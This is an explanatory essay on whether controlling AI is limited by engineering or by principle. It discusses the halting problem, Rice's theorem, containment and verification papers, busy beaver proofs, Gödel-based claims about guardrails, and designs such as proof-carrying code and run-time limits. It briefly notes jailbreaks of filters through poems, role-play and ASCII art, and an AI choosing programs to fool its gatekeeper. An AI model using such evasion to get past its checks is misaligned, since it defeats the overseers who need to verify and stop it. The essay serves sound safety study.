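# Is the difficulty of controlling AI a matter of engineering or of principle?

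## What separates a limit of engineering from a limit of principle?

The control problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is the question of how people can keep an AI system within bounds they have set, and correct or stop it when it leaves them, even if it becomes more capable than they are. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces the worry to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. Researchers still disagree about whether this is a hard engineering problem or whether logic, physics or human values set a limit that no computer can remove.

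Suppose an AI system writes and runs small programs, and nobody can guarantee that all of them will be harmless. One person wants a bigger computer to test a billion programs instead of a million. Another answers that no computer is big enough, because a guarantee has to cover programs nobody has tested.

Some writers treat the difficulty of controlling AI as a limit of engineering, and others as a limit of principle. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2022) quotes a writer named Baumann, who calls the problem "just an engineering challenge", expects large investments to solve it and puts the chance of success at about 80%. Yampolskiy also quotes a summary of the opposite view, which Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, editors of the journal *The New Atlantis*, defend: hard ethical questions "will not yield to" better software or faster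 computers. The two sides have somewhat different problems in mind. Baumann means an AI that follows its operators' goals, while Keiper and Schulman mean an AI that would have to behave well in a world where people disagree about which outcomes are good.

A limit of engineering is a difficulty that more computing power, money, time or skill would remove. A limit of principle follows from logic, mathematics, physics or how the task is defined, so more of these resources would not remove it.

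### Control, prediction, verification and alignment

Much of the confusion comes from treating four aims as one. Control means keeping a system's behaviour within bounds people have set, including being able to correct or stop it. Prediction means saying in advance what the system will do. Verification means establishing that the system meets a written requirement, and its strictest form is formal verification, which uses a machine-checked mathematical proof. Alignment means making the system's aims and behaviour fit what people want, so that they have less to enforce from outside.

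Each can exist without the others. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot change it. A thermostat holds a room at twenty degrees without predicting who will open a window. A bank could have a flawless proof that its program charges exactly the fee in its specification (the written or learned statement of what a system should and should not do) and still overcharge every customer because someone entered the wrong fee. Parents rely on a good babysitter whom nobody has verified.

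Control and alignment can differ, as in Yampolskiy's example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe spot. Under aligned control, it drives to a rest stop, since the passenger probably needs a toilet. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym, because a workout would do the passenger good. A passenger can therefore have control with very little alignment, as on the highway, or may benefit without having any control, as at the gym.

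*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines control as the ability to influence a system towards the states one desires. On its account, control is not enough for safety, since people often make unsafe choices. A theorem about one of the four aims therefore proves little about the other three. For example, a proof that nobody can predict an AI's next move leaves open whether the AI could be contained.

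### All programs and one program

An algorithm is a procedure whose steps are definite enough for a machine to follow, and a program is an algorithm written in a language that a computer can execute. To reason about all computers at once, mathematicians use the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules, and it can carry out any computation that a modern computer can. The device matters to the dispute because it has unlimited time and memory. If no Turing machine can do a job, a faster computer cannot do it either, since it only takes the same steps sooner.

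Mathematicians call a yes-or-no question about a whole class of cases undecidable when no single program answers it correctly in every case. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, stresses that the question can still be answerable for individual cases. No procedure will prove or refute every mathematical statement, it notes, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable.

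Some single programs are harder to judge. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who must decide from the code which of an AI assistant's programs may run. No program may ever open the safe, which stands for any forbidden act. One program searches the even numbers above two for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. That program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is true. The conjecture was still open in November 2026, and trial runs of up to a million steps found no exception. If the conjecture is false, a fast enough computer will reach the exception. If it is true, no run will ever show that, but a proof would, though the usual axioms might not be enough to prove it. The gatekeeper lacks knowledge about this one program that somebody may yet supply.

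Pérez-Acle's theorem shows that if the gatekeeper must base every clearance on evidence that a machine can check in finite time, any rulebook that clears only safe programs will miss some safe program. Somebody can add a rule for that program, but the longer rulebook will miss another. This is much weaker than the claim that every such rulebook misses the same program.

Such theorems describe the worst case, the hardest instance a method must handle. Yampolskiy deliberately concentrates on this case, which for him is a superintelligence (a system well beyond the best human experts in practically every field) that keeps improving itself. His example of an easy case is a tic-tac-toe program, whose source code people can verify completely. He reasons that whoever can handle the worst case can handle anything milder. But a proof that the worst case cannot be handled leaves the milder cases open.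 Even Großmann, who holds that alignment is not solvable in general, concedes that the question remains open for restricted systems.

How often the hard cases turn up depends on who chooses the programs. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs designed to refer to their own gatekeeper, and found that the obstruction came from the designed programs and was not typical. But the random programs weren't chosen to fool a gatekeeper. An attacker would choose programs for that purpose, and so might an AI whose aims conflict with the gatekeeper's.

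### What would remove the obstacle?

A useful test for any alleged limit is to ask what, if anything, would overcome it: more computing power, a better algorithm, more information, a different design, or a weaker demand. If a faster machine or a better algorithm would be enough, the limit is one of engineering. Information is a mixed case, because people can install another camera but cannot get next year's news today. A different design or a weaker demand avoids the limit by changing the task, but a theorem that establishes the limit still holds for the original task. People who say that control is impossible in principle often mean that no acceptable change of design or demand would avoid the limit, which is a much larger claim than the theorem they cite.

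Whether the gatekeeper can judge every program depends on the rule. If the rule is "never open the safe", no amount of computing power is enough. If it is weakened to "do not open the safe within the first million steps", the gatekeeper can judge any program by running it for a million steps and watching. However, Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker that is always right must use essentially all of the permitted steps on some program. If the step limit is large enough, the check is therefore possible in principle but requires more computation than anyone can carry out.

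A question is intractable when it has an answer in principle, but the computation needed to find it grows too fast with the size of the case. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) treats this as a separate obstacle to verifying AI, because safety is undecidable for programs in general but decidable for a fixed finite structure, though deciding it can take an impractical amount of computation. By the strict definition, intractability is a limit of engineering, since enough computing power would remove it. But if the computation doubles with every added component, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more components.

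Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the impossibility results that bear on AI into five classes by their underlying mechanism. The test has a different outcome for each class.

| Class | Where the obstacle comes from | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Finite rules have to cover endlessly many cases | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever halt | No computer; a narrower class of programs avoids it |
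| Indistinguishability | Different causes leave the same traces | Behaviour alone does not separate what people want from how well they plan | Another kind of information, or added assumptions |
| Induction | Finite experience fits many different rules | Averaged over all conceivable problems, every learning method does equally well | Knowledge of which problems actually occur |
| Trade-offs | Reasonable demands conflict | Arrow's theorem: no way of combining voters' rankings has every desirable property | Giving up one of the demands |
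| Intractability | The cost outgrows any budget | Some functions that a deep neural network computes cheaply need an enormous shallow one | A different design; a faster computer helps with small cases |

Brcic and Yampolskiy consider the deductive results the most damaging for AI safety because those results rule out a 100% guarantee. They add that high-probability guarantees remain attainable. Under the test, a weaker demand therefore avoids the obstacle, and the remaining question is whether that demand is good enough.

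### A scale from the steam engine to the impossible

Many people in AI safety describe how hard they think alignment is using a scale that Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic drew. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) reproduces the scale, which runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, to impossible. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, thinks it quite possible that alignment is about as hard as the Apollo programme and is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

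Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, describes a spectrum of difficulty from "very easy to impossible" and divides it into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the pessimistic scenario, it says, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" because it is "simply an empirical fact" that people cannot control a more capable system. An empirical fact can hold without a theorem to prove it, and a new design might overturn it, so even the pessimistic end of the spectrum need not be a limit of principle. Anthropic also cautioned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, which makes it hard to tell from present successes which scenario we are in.

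*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay, tries to measure difficulty in person-years of work, using rough estimates made with the help of AI models. Making steam engines safe took some 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, while Apollo and the rocketry that led up to it took about 3.5 million. P versus NP is further along the scale of difficulty than Apollo, yet it might need only 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in all. The essay concludes that beyond Apollo the scale no longer measures effort but how badly a problem needs a new idea, which money cannot simply buy. AI safety has taken between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years so far, and the essay guesses that it will prove harder than steam-engine safety and probably easier than Apollo.

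*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that people may well die even if aligning AI takes no more effort than the steam engine did. In a hypothetical case, an engineer in 1765 must build the first steam-powered vehicle and will die if it fails. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built one in 1769, left out the brakes because no earlier steam device had needed any. Even an easy problem can kill people who get only one attempt at it. Readers replied that a world where alignment is that easy may be one where the first attempt need not succeed. The argument seems sound for any world where the first attempt must succeed. The engineer there has no second attempt, and that is a difficulty of engineering that no computer can remedy.

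### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy places the difficulty of controlling AI among limits of principle. He writes that computer scientists normally show that a problem does not belong to a class of unsolvable ones before investing in a solution, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that advanced AI can be controlled. Von Wendt and Ellen summarize his paper in *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, where they put the burden of proof on whoever claims that the problem is solvable and say that the proof should ideally be constructive, meaning that it exhibits a method. The publisher's announcement of Yampolskiy's 2024 book, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, concludes that nobody should develop AI without such proof.

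Yampolskiy himself quotes some of the best replies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, distinguishes "impossible" as in a mathematical proof from stated axioms from "impossible" as in "I can't see any way to do that." Saying that a heavier-than-air flying machine is impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that not knowing a solution now is no strong evidence that none exists. Yampolskiy also concedes that he found no rigorous proof among those who call AI uncontrollable. Neither side has a proof, and the lack of one on either side doesn't prove the other right.

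He does offer a proof of his own, in which an AI under explicit control is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. Brcic and Yampolskiy list this result as holding "under degenerate conditions", and observe that the same reasoning rules out perfect explicit control of other people and of oneself. Armies and hospitals manage with staff who could not carry out that order either, and a switch that cuts the power works whether or not the AI can obey it. The paradox rules out perfect obedience to every possible command, but control in the sense of keeping a system within bounds does not require that.

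The burden-of-proof argument is stronger as a rule for action. Drug companies, for example, must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. Applied to AI, the rule doesn't require a proof that control is impossible, only high stakes and real uncertainty about whether AI can be controlled. But it does require a standard of proof. Yampolskiy asks for complete safety because he thinks partial safety means nothing when extinction is possible. No bridge or medicine meets that standard, and he and Brcic leave open in their survey what probability would be enough.

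*The Control Problem*, a 2023 essay that asks whether controlling AI is an unsolved problem or an unsolvable one, compares it to the search for perpetual motion. Centuries of failed machines made perpetual motion look doubtful, but the law of conservation of energy settled the question. People who think AI is uncontrollable need a comparable result, and their most common candidate is the undecidability of the halting problem.

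## What do the halting problem and Rice's theorem prove about checking an AI?

Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. A program that adds two numbers halts once it has the sum, while a program that counts up from one until it reaches zero never halts. The halting problem is the task of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program will halt. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no single program can do this correctly in every case.

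### A program that does the opposite of what its checker predicts

Suppose that somebody sells a program called Check. A buyer gives Check the text of any program together with an input, and Check always finishes with a correct answer, either "halts" or "runs forever". The buyer can then write a short program called Contrary:

1. Contrary receives the text of some program.
2. It runs Check to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input.
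3. If Check answers "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Check answers "runs forever", Contrary halts.

The buyer now gives Contrary its own text. If Check outputs "halts", Contrary loops forever, and if Check outputs "runs forever", Contrary halts. Check is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

The same construction defeats real checkers. For example, a crude checker might run a program for a million steps and answer "runs forever" if the program is still going. The Contrary for this checker runs the checker, which takes more than a million steps, receives the answer "runs forever" and then halts. A checker that waits for a billion steps can judge this Contrary correctly, but it fails on a new Contrary that contains the billion-step checker.

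However, the halting problem is decidable for any single program. A specific program either halts or doesn't, as *Computability and Physical Theories* (2018) points out, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, so deciding whether programs halt "will never become routine", and "new and ever more clever solutions will always be required".

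The impossibility also depends on the question having no deadline. *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics* says, "You only get in trouble with infinity!" With a deadline, running the program until then would be enough to answer the question, as it was for the gatekeeper's million-step rule.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to almost any other question about a program's output. A program computes a function, which gives an output for each input, or none if the program never finishes. Rice proved that if some computable functions have a property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's function has the property.

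The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives the full proof, which turns a checker for any such property into a checker for halting. Let Good be a program that has the property, and assume that a program that never outputs anything lacks it. (If the silent program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) To find out whether some program X halts on its own text, we can write a new program that first runs X on that text, ignores the result and then does whatever Good does. If X halts, the new program computes the same function as Good, so it has the property. If X runs forever, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. A checker that could always detect the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

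Rice's theorem applies only to what a program computes, so it doesn't rule out checking how the program is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting. Searching a program's text for a forbidden command is just as easy. The theorem doesn't cover speed either, because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function.

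The theorem also allows checkers that sometimes give no verdict. A tool can approve programs it proves harmless and reject the rest, as long as its users can tolerate the false alarms.

### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021; preprint 2016) applies this reasoning to a superintelligence. It describes the AI as a program R that receives the state of the world as input D, and it defines two functions. Harm(R, D) determines whether running R on D will harm humans. Control(R, D) blocks the run if it will and allows it otherwise.

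To show that nobody can write Harm, they construct a program called HaltHarm. It takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and then executes HarmHumans(), a command that harms people and finishes in finite time. T cannot hurt anyone, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world, so HaltHarm harms people exactly if T halts. If Harm were right about every program, it would be right about HaltHarm, and could be used to decide whether any T halts on any I. No program can decide that, so the harming problem is undecidable. This is their Theorem 1, and the proof is sound.

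Theorem 1 is about all programs, though, so Alfonseca and colleagues need further assumptions to connect it to a single superintelligence. They assume that the AI can simulate a universal Turing machine, which is a machine that can run any other from its description. They also assume that the AI's input includes everything such a machine could receive and that its language contains HarmHumans(). From this they derive Corollary 3, that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

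The corollary follows from Theorem 1 without the assumption if it is about all programs, but if it is about a given superintelligence, the assumption is not enough to prove it. For example, a program could run any other program it receives but skip the command HarmHumans() wherever it occurs. This program can simulate every Turing machine, and its language contains the harmful command, yet it never harms anyone. The corollary does apply to an AI that carries out whatever program it receives, including harmful commands.

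The definition of Control is also very demanding, because it requires the controller to allow every harmless run. A controller that blocks everything is easy to write and perfectly safe, but useless. A controller that blocks any program it cannot clear within an hour is nearly as easy to write, and its usefulness depends on how many harmless programs it blocks.

The 2021 version sets up the problem oddly. It assumes that people can already contain the AI perfectly, then asks whether experts who test it in containment could verify that it is harmless enough to release. On this reading, the theorem limits verification but not containment.

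Alfonseca and colleagues concede that deciding whether a machine is harmful could in the best case be done with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They also point out that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app will not set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use smartphones every day. They say it is not obvious whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and that "computability theory cannot answer this question". A low error rate on ordinary programs would also offer little assurance if the AI or an attacker chose the program to be checked.

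The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* gave the public a stronger claim, that the team had shown it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, explained there that a containment algorithm might halt its own operations, and that people would then not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. A deadline would remove that uncertainty, because the AI would stay switched off unless the algorithm had cleared it by a set time. Motherboard (2016), an online magazine that covered the preprint, noted that people might still make an algorithm behave properly even if no other algorithm can predict it. Manuel Alfonseca doubted this, telling the magazine that it would not be feasible to make sure a superintelligence never causes harm. That is his opinion,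 and the theorem does not establish it.

### Why speed does not help

A faster computer can decide the same questions as a slower one. So can a quantum computer, because an ordinary computer can simulate it, though perhaps extremely slowly. Real computers have finite memory, so it is decidable in principle whether their programs halt, but as memory grows, the check soon requires more time or memory than any machine could provide.

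In 1939 Turing imagined an oracle, a box much more powerful than a fast computer, that could determine in a single step whether any ordinary program halts. With it, a gatekeeper who must decide which of an AI assistant's programs might open a safe could judge every ordinary program correctly. The gatekeeper would write a search through every input and every number of steps for a case in which the safe opens, then use the oracle to determine whether the search ever ends. If it never ends, the program cannot open the safe.

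But such a box gives answers only about programs that contain no box, and anyone who has one can build it into new programs. For any checker that uses a box, somebody could write a Contrary that also uses one and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A stronger box could judge these programs, but people could build that box into programs too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting endless hierarchy of ever harder problems. Even for ordinary programs, the original box cannot always tell whether a program halts on every possible input.

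So if the AI runs on the same kind of machine as its checker, a general checker is again impossible. In this respect undecidability is a limit of principle in the fullest sense, since it would still apply to programs running on an imaginary machine that could do what no ordinary computer can.

### The reply from Cambridge

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) does not dispute Theorem 1, whose core it traces to Rice. Its main objection is that the theorem covers arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. It also disputes the assumption that connects the theorem to superintelligence, which is that a superintelligence would have to run arbitrary programs. CSER argues that the problems people want an AI to solve are not arbitrary, so engineers could build an AI that surpasses humans at all their routine tasks but doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca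 and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper and pencil is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that such a person could run any program but would choose which ones to run for a reason, and that hardly anyone would call people unpredictable in principle.

A question about a single fixed program can be undecidable if it covers every input the program might receive. For example, some programs run any other program they are given, and no checker can determine for every input whether such a program will halt. The same is true of an AI agent that runs whatever code its users send. The reply that an AI is a particular program, not an arbitrary one, therefore holds only if engineers restrict either what the AI runs or what the code can do once it is running.

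Self-modification is a harder case for CSER, because a system that rewrites itself does not remain the program that engineers studied. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment. It then proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system certified as safe, whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe across rewrites. The paper concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate.

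This conclusion does not hold for every system. A chess program that rewrites its strategy every night will still produce only legal moves if all its output passes through a fixed filter that blocks everything else. The paper would presumably call this program narrow, and how much generality a system can keep behind such a filter is an open question.

CSER accepts that programs can be very complex and have unintended consequences, and it calls this a great potential source of risk. But it also says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort". Very small Turing machines are a good test of that claim.

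### The busy beaver

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented the busy beaver game, a competition among Turing machines with the same number of states, which are the rows of their rule tables. The machines use only the symbols 0 and 1 and start on a tape full of zeros. The winner is the machine that takes the most steps before halting, and S(n) is the number of steps the winner takes when the machines have n states. Anyone who knew S(n) could decide whether any n-state machine in the game halts by running it for that many steps and checking whether it was still going. Since no program can decide this for every machine, no program can compute S(n) for every n.

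Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver game to show how hard containment would be. In 2021 mathematicians knew the winners only for machines with up to four states. The best five-state machine anyone had found halted after 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 others behaved irregularly, and nobody had proved that they ran forever. Alfonseca and colleagues reason that a superintelligence would be much bigger than a five-state machine, so judging it should be harder.

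An online collaboration has since settled all of those machines. In spring 2024 it completed a proof that S(5) is 47,176,870, using Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the proof works. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but most are copies of one another or differ only in rules they never use, which leaves 181,385,789 to examine. The collaboration wrote a series of programs called deciders, each of which can settle a large family of machines. Most deciders look for a set of situations that includes the machine's starting point, that the machine can't leave, and in which it never halts. Finding such a set proves that the machine runs forever.

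No decider could settle thirteen of the machines, so each needed its own proof. One of them settles into a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, which would take over 10^26 years on a computer running a billion billion steps per second. The proof for another took almost 7,000 lines of Coq. Yet the complete proof ran in about 13 hours on an ordinary laptop, and later in 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. The obstacle for these machines was a shortage of ideas rather than of computing power. Marxen and Buntrock had found the winning machine in 1989, and in 1990 the mathematician Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove it was the winner.

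This supports CSER on the main point. Alfonseca and colleagues chose these machines as examples of how hard the problem is, and people worked through them one at a time. The result also counts against the 2021 paper's claim that a checker must simulate a program to find out whether it is harmful, since the deciders classify machines without fully simulating them. Anyone who trusts Coq can trust the result without repeating the work, after reading only a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions. A checker can thus be much simpler than whatever found the proof.

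The six-state machines are evidence for the other side. Of the roughly 33 billion to examine, about 1,214 were still unresolved when Blanchard and colleagues wrote in 2025. One of these, nicknamed Antihydra, is equivalent to a puzzle about numbers. The puzzle starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, then subtracts a half if the number was odd. Antihydra halts only if, at some point, the odd numbers so far outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Nobody designed this machine to be difficult. It turned up in a list of all six-state machines, so CSER is wrong if it means that intractable behaviour always takes deliberate effort. Such machines are rare, however, as only about one in 27 million is unresolved.

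Antihydra also shows that accepting a small error rate means trusting the model used to estimate it. Blanchard and colleagues estimate the chance that Antihydra ever halts at about 4.84 × 10^−224,394,395, but their model treats the sequence as if it were random. They warn that bad models of this kind can predict with certainty that a machine will halt when mathematicians have proved that it never does.

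Larger machines can encode famous problems. A 744-state machine halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is false. A 748-state machine halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict themselves, and if they are consistent, they cannot prove that it runs forever. So a given set of axioms can be too weak to settle whether even one particular program halts, although stronger axioms might settle it.

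The step from small machines to a superintelligence is weaker than it looks, because a larger machine isn't necessarily harder to judge. A machine with a million states that writes a million 1s and stops is easy to judge. Finding S(n) requires judging every machine with n states, including the hardest, whereas the builders of an AI have to judge only the system they build. Their task is easier only if they avoid building a system that is hard to judge.

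### Gödel's theorem and AI safeguards

The problem with the 748-state machine comes from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. The theorem says that if a consistent set of axioms covers ordinary arithmetic and a program can list them, there is some statement about numbers that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The halting problem shows why. If trustworthy axioms settled every such statement, a program could solve the halting problem by searching through all their proofs until it found one that a given machine halts or one that it never halts.

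A checker that relies on proofs will therefore fail to approve some safe programs, as the gatekeeper in Pérez-Acle's theorem does. But it will not approve a dangerous program as long as its axioms are true.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), of the US standards institute NIST, uses Gödel's theorem to argue that some harmful prompts will get through any set of guardrails. Guardrails are the rules and filters that block forbidden requests to a chatbot.

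Vassilev first shows that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by putting a harmless sentence about the weather in front of it. Vassilev then considers the statement that every program which outputs a given prompt is longer than some number n. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. But once n is large enough, no checker can prove it of any of them. If a checker could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and then output the prompt that the proof was about. Apart from a fixed part, this program only has to contain the number n, which takes about 30 binary digits when n is a billion. The program would therefore be far shorter than n, yet it would output a prompt that no program so short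 can output, which is a contradiction.

The reasoning up to this point holds, and it follows a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. But it does not support the conclusion about guardrails. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that produces the prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without that information. The prompts in the proof also come from a set that Vassilev defines as the ones the policy blocks. Suppose a bank's chatbot accepts ten fixed questions and rejects everything else. The theorem applies to it because it blocks infinitely many prompts, yet no forbidden prompt gets through.

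Vassilev also offers a version for real chatbots, which accept only prompts of limited length, but its proof has a gap. Any such prompt has a program of about the same length that contains it, so for large n the statement is false of every prompt. Vassilev counts this case as a success because a false statement has no proof, but the theorem was supposed to establish that there is a true statement that has no proof.

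Vassilev's practical evidence is stronger than his theorem. Attackers have got past filters with poems, role-play and pictures made of keyboard characters, and he cites a public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. A request such as "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could also come from either a historian or a thief, and the filter may be unable to tell which because it lacks information about the user. That is a different problem from lacking a proof. Vassilev recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules, which is sensible whether or not the theorem applies.

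In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider compares the order "Disobey!" with Gödel's unprovable statements. The resemblance is loose, since Gödel's statements are definite claims about numbers, while nobody can carry out the order. Haider also argues from Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's. Under this theorem, any set of axioms that proves "if A is provable, then A is true" also proves A.

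Haider argues that to verify its own safety, an AI must prove that if its safety is provable, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that it is safe even if it is dangerous, so its proof would be worthless. Löb's theorem is correct, but the argument fails for two reasons. A verifier does not have to start from that conditional statement; it can prove safety directly from the program's text, just as the busy beaver collaboration proved that particular machines never halt. And if the axioms are true, they cannot prove the conditional statement about a dangerous AI, because they would then also prove that the AI is safe, which is false.

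Löb's theorem creates a difficulty for an AI that has to approve its own successor. In Haider's example, a system called Deep Thought 1.0 acts only when it can prove that the consequences are good, and it has to design Deep Thought 2.0. It could approve all the successor's future actions at once if it could prove that whatever the successor proves is true, but it cannot prove this in general if the successor uses the same axioms or stronger ones. It may still be able to prove something more specific from the successor's code, such as that no instruction in it can ever open the safe. Whether it can depends largely on how the successor is built.

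## Can an AI be built so that its safety can be proved?

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that judges every program correctly, but engineers do not have to accept every program. They can reject the doubtful ones, write only programs that are easy to judge, limit what a program does while it runs, or require its author to prove it safe. Each approach has drawbacks, illustrated here by Searcher, the gatekeeper's program that opens the safe if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture.

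### Four ways round undecidability

The simplest way is to let the checker answer "unknown". The gatekeeper then clears only the programs that the checker can prove harmless. In Searcher, the checker finds an instruction that opens the safe, cannot prove that the program never reaches it, and returns "unknown". If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the gatekeeper has rejected a harmless program. As long as the checker's rules are sound, no dangerous program gets through, but the gatekeeper is less useful because it also rejects some harmless ones. Programmers can reduce these rejections by writing in a style the checker can follow.

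Engineers can also use a restricted language in which every program ends. Such a language might allow a loop only if the program fixes the number of rounds before the loop starts. Nobody can write Searcher in it, because its search has no preset number of rounds. They could write a version that stops after testing the first million even numbers, and the gatekeeper could judge it by running it with the safe disconnected. The language rules out open-ended tasks, such as waiting for customers' requests for as long as the shop exists, and also some programs that would always end.

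A limit enforced at run time works without anyone having to judge the program in advance. A supervisor program can count Searcher's steps and stop it after a million. But a program that opens the safe on its third step would finish long before the cutoff, so the supervisor also has to limit actions, by blocking the instruction that opens the safe. Searcher can then run forever without doing harm. However, the supervisor may interrupt a program at a bad moment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose controller nobody can safely switch off while the car is moving. Such a system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

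Finally, the gatekeeper can demand a proof of safety along with the program, which computer scientists call proof-carrying code. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls the mathematician David Hilbert's definition, from about a hundred years ago, of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "if A, then B". A simple program can check such a list line by line, however hard it was to find. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a proof checker. Searcher's author would have to supply a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, and the gatekeeper rejects the program until somebody finds one. This method also excludes some safe programs, but it shifts the work of proving safety to the author, who ought to know why the program is safe.

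### Does halting secure anything about harm?

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) combine a restricted design with a limit at run time. They accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They would build AI from parts that provably have a desired property, joined by operations that preserve it, instead of checking finished systems.

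Melo and colleagues' main example of such a property is halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so a network with finitely many layers always finishes. A chatbot finishes because its operators cap the length of its answers. An AI agent, which calls the chatbot repeatedly until it reaches a goal, may never finish. They would therefore add a counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state that no input can make it leave.

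They also assume a "judge function", a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. If the system always halts and its input has L bits, alignment is decidable, because somebody could run the system on all 2^L inputs and give each result to the judge. But a 125-character message allows about 10^301 inputs, too many to test. Melo and colleagues prefer to filter outputs as they appear. If the judge returns "false", the system gives a harmless stock answer instead. This also requires the system to halt, since otherwise the judge may have no output to check.

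A guarantee that a program halts proves less than the paper's title suggests. Suppose a program receives a number n, runs Searcher for n steps, and opens the safe if Searcher has found an exception by then. This program halts on every input, but there is an input that makes it open the safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A method that could answer the same question for every program put in Searcher's place would solve the halting problem. Melo and colleagues get decidability only because they also fix the length of the input.

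Halting also doesn't make a program harmless, since it could open the safe immediately and then stop. Melo and colleagues concede that halting makes alignment decidable without guaranteeing it, and that engineers could use the same kind of filter to build a provably misaligned system. Halting directly prevents only the harm of not stopping, as in their example of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until it causes a flood. The judge function has to protect against everything else, and they call defining it the main difficulty in practice.

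They also suggest giving the AI a penalty that builds up as it runs and eventually exceeds any possible reward, so that it does best by stopping. This is weaker than the counter because it works only if the AI really pursues the objective its designers wrote down, which is what they wanted to settle.

### Real machines have finite memory

Unlike Turing's machine, which has an endless tape, a real computer has finite memory. A computer with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states. If it runs for more than 2^M steps without new input, it must have been in some state twice, and from then on it repeats forever. Watching it for that long would therefore show whether it halts. Given enough time, the same method settles any question about which states the machine can reach.

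This reply is correct, but one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 states. Melo and colleagues therefore want designers to set the limit at something like 2^80 steps. A computer that does a billion billion steps per second would take two weeks to run that many.

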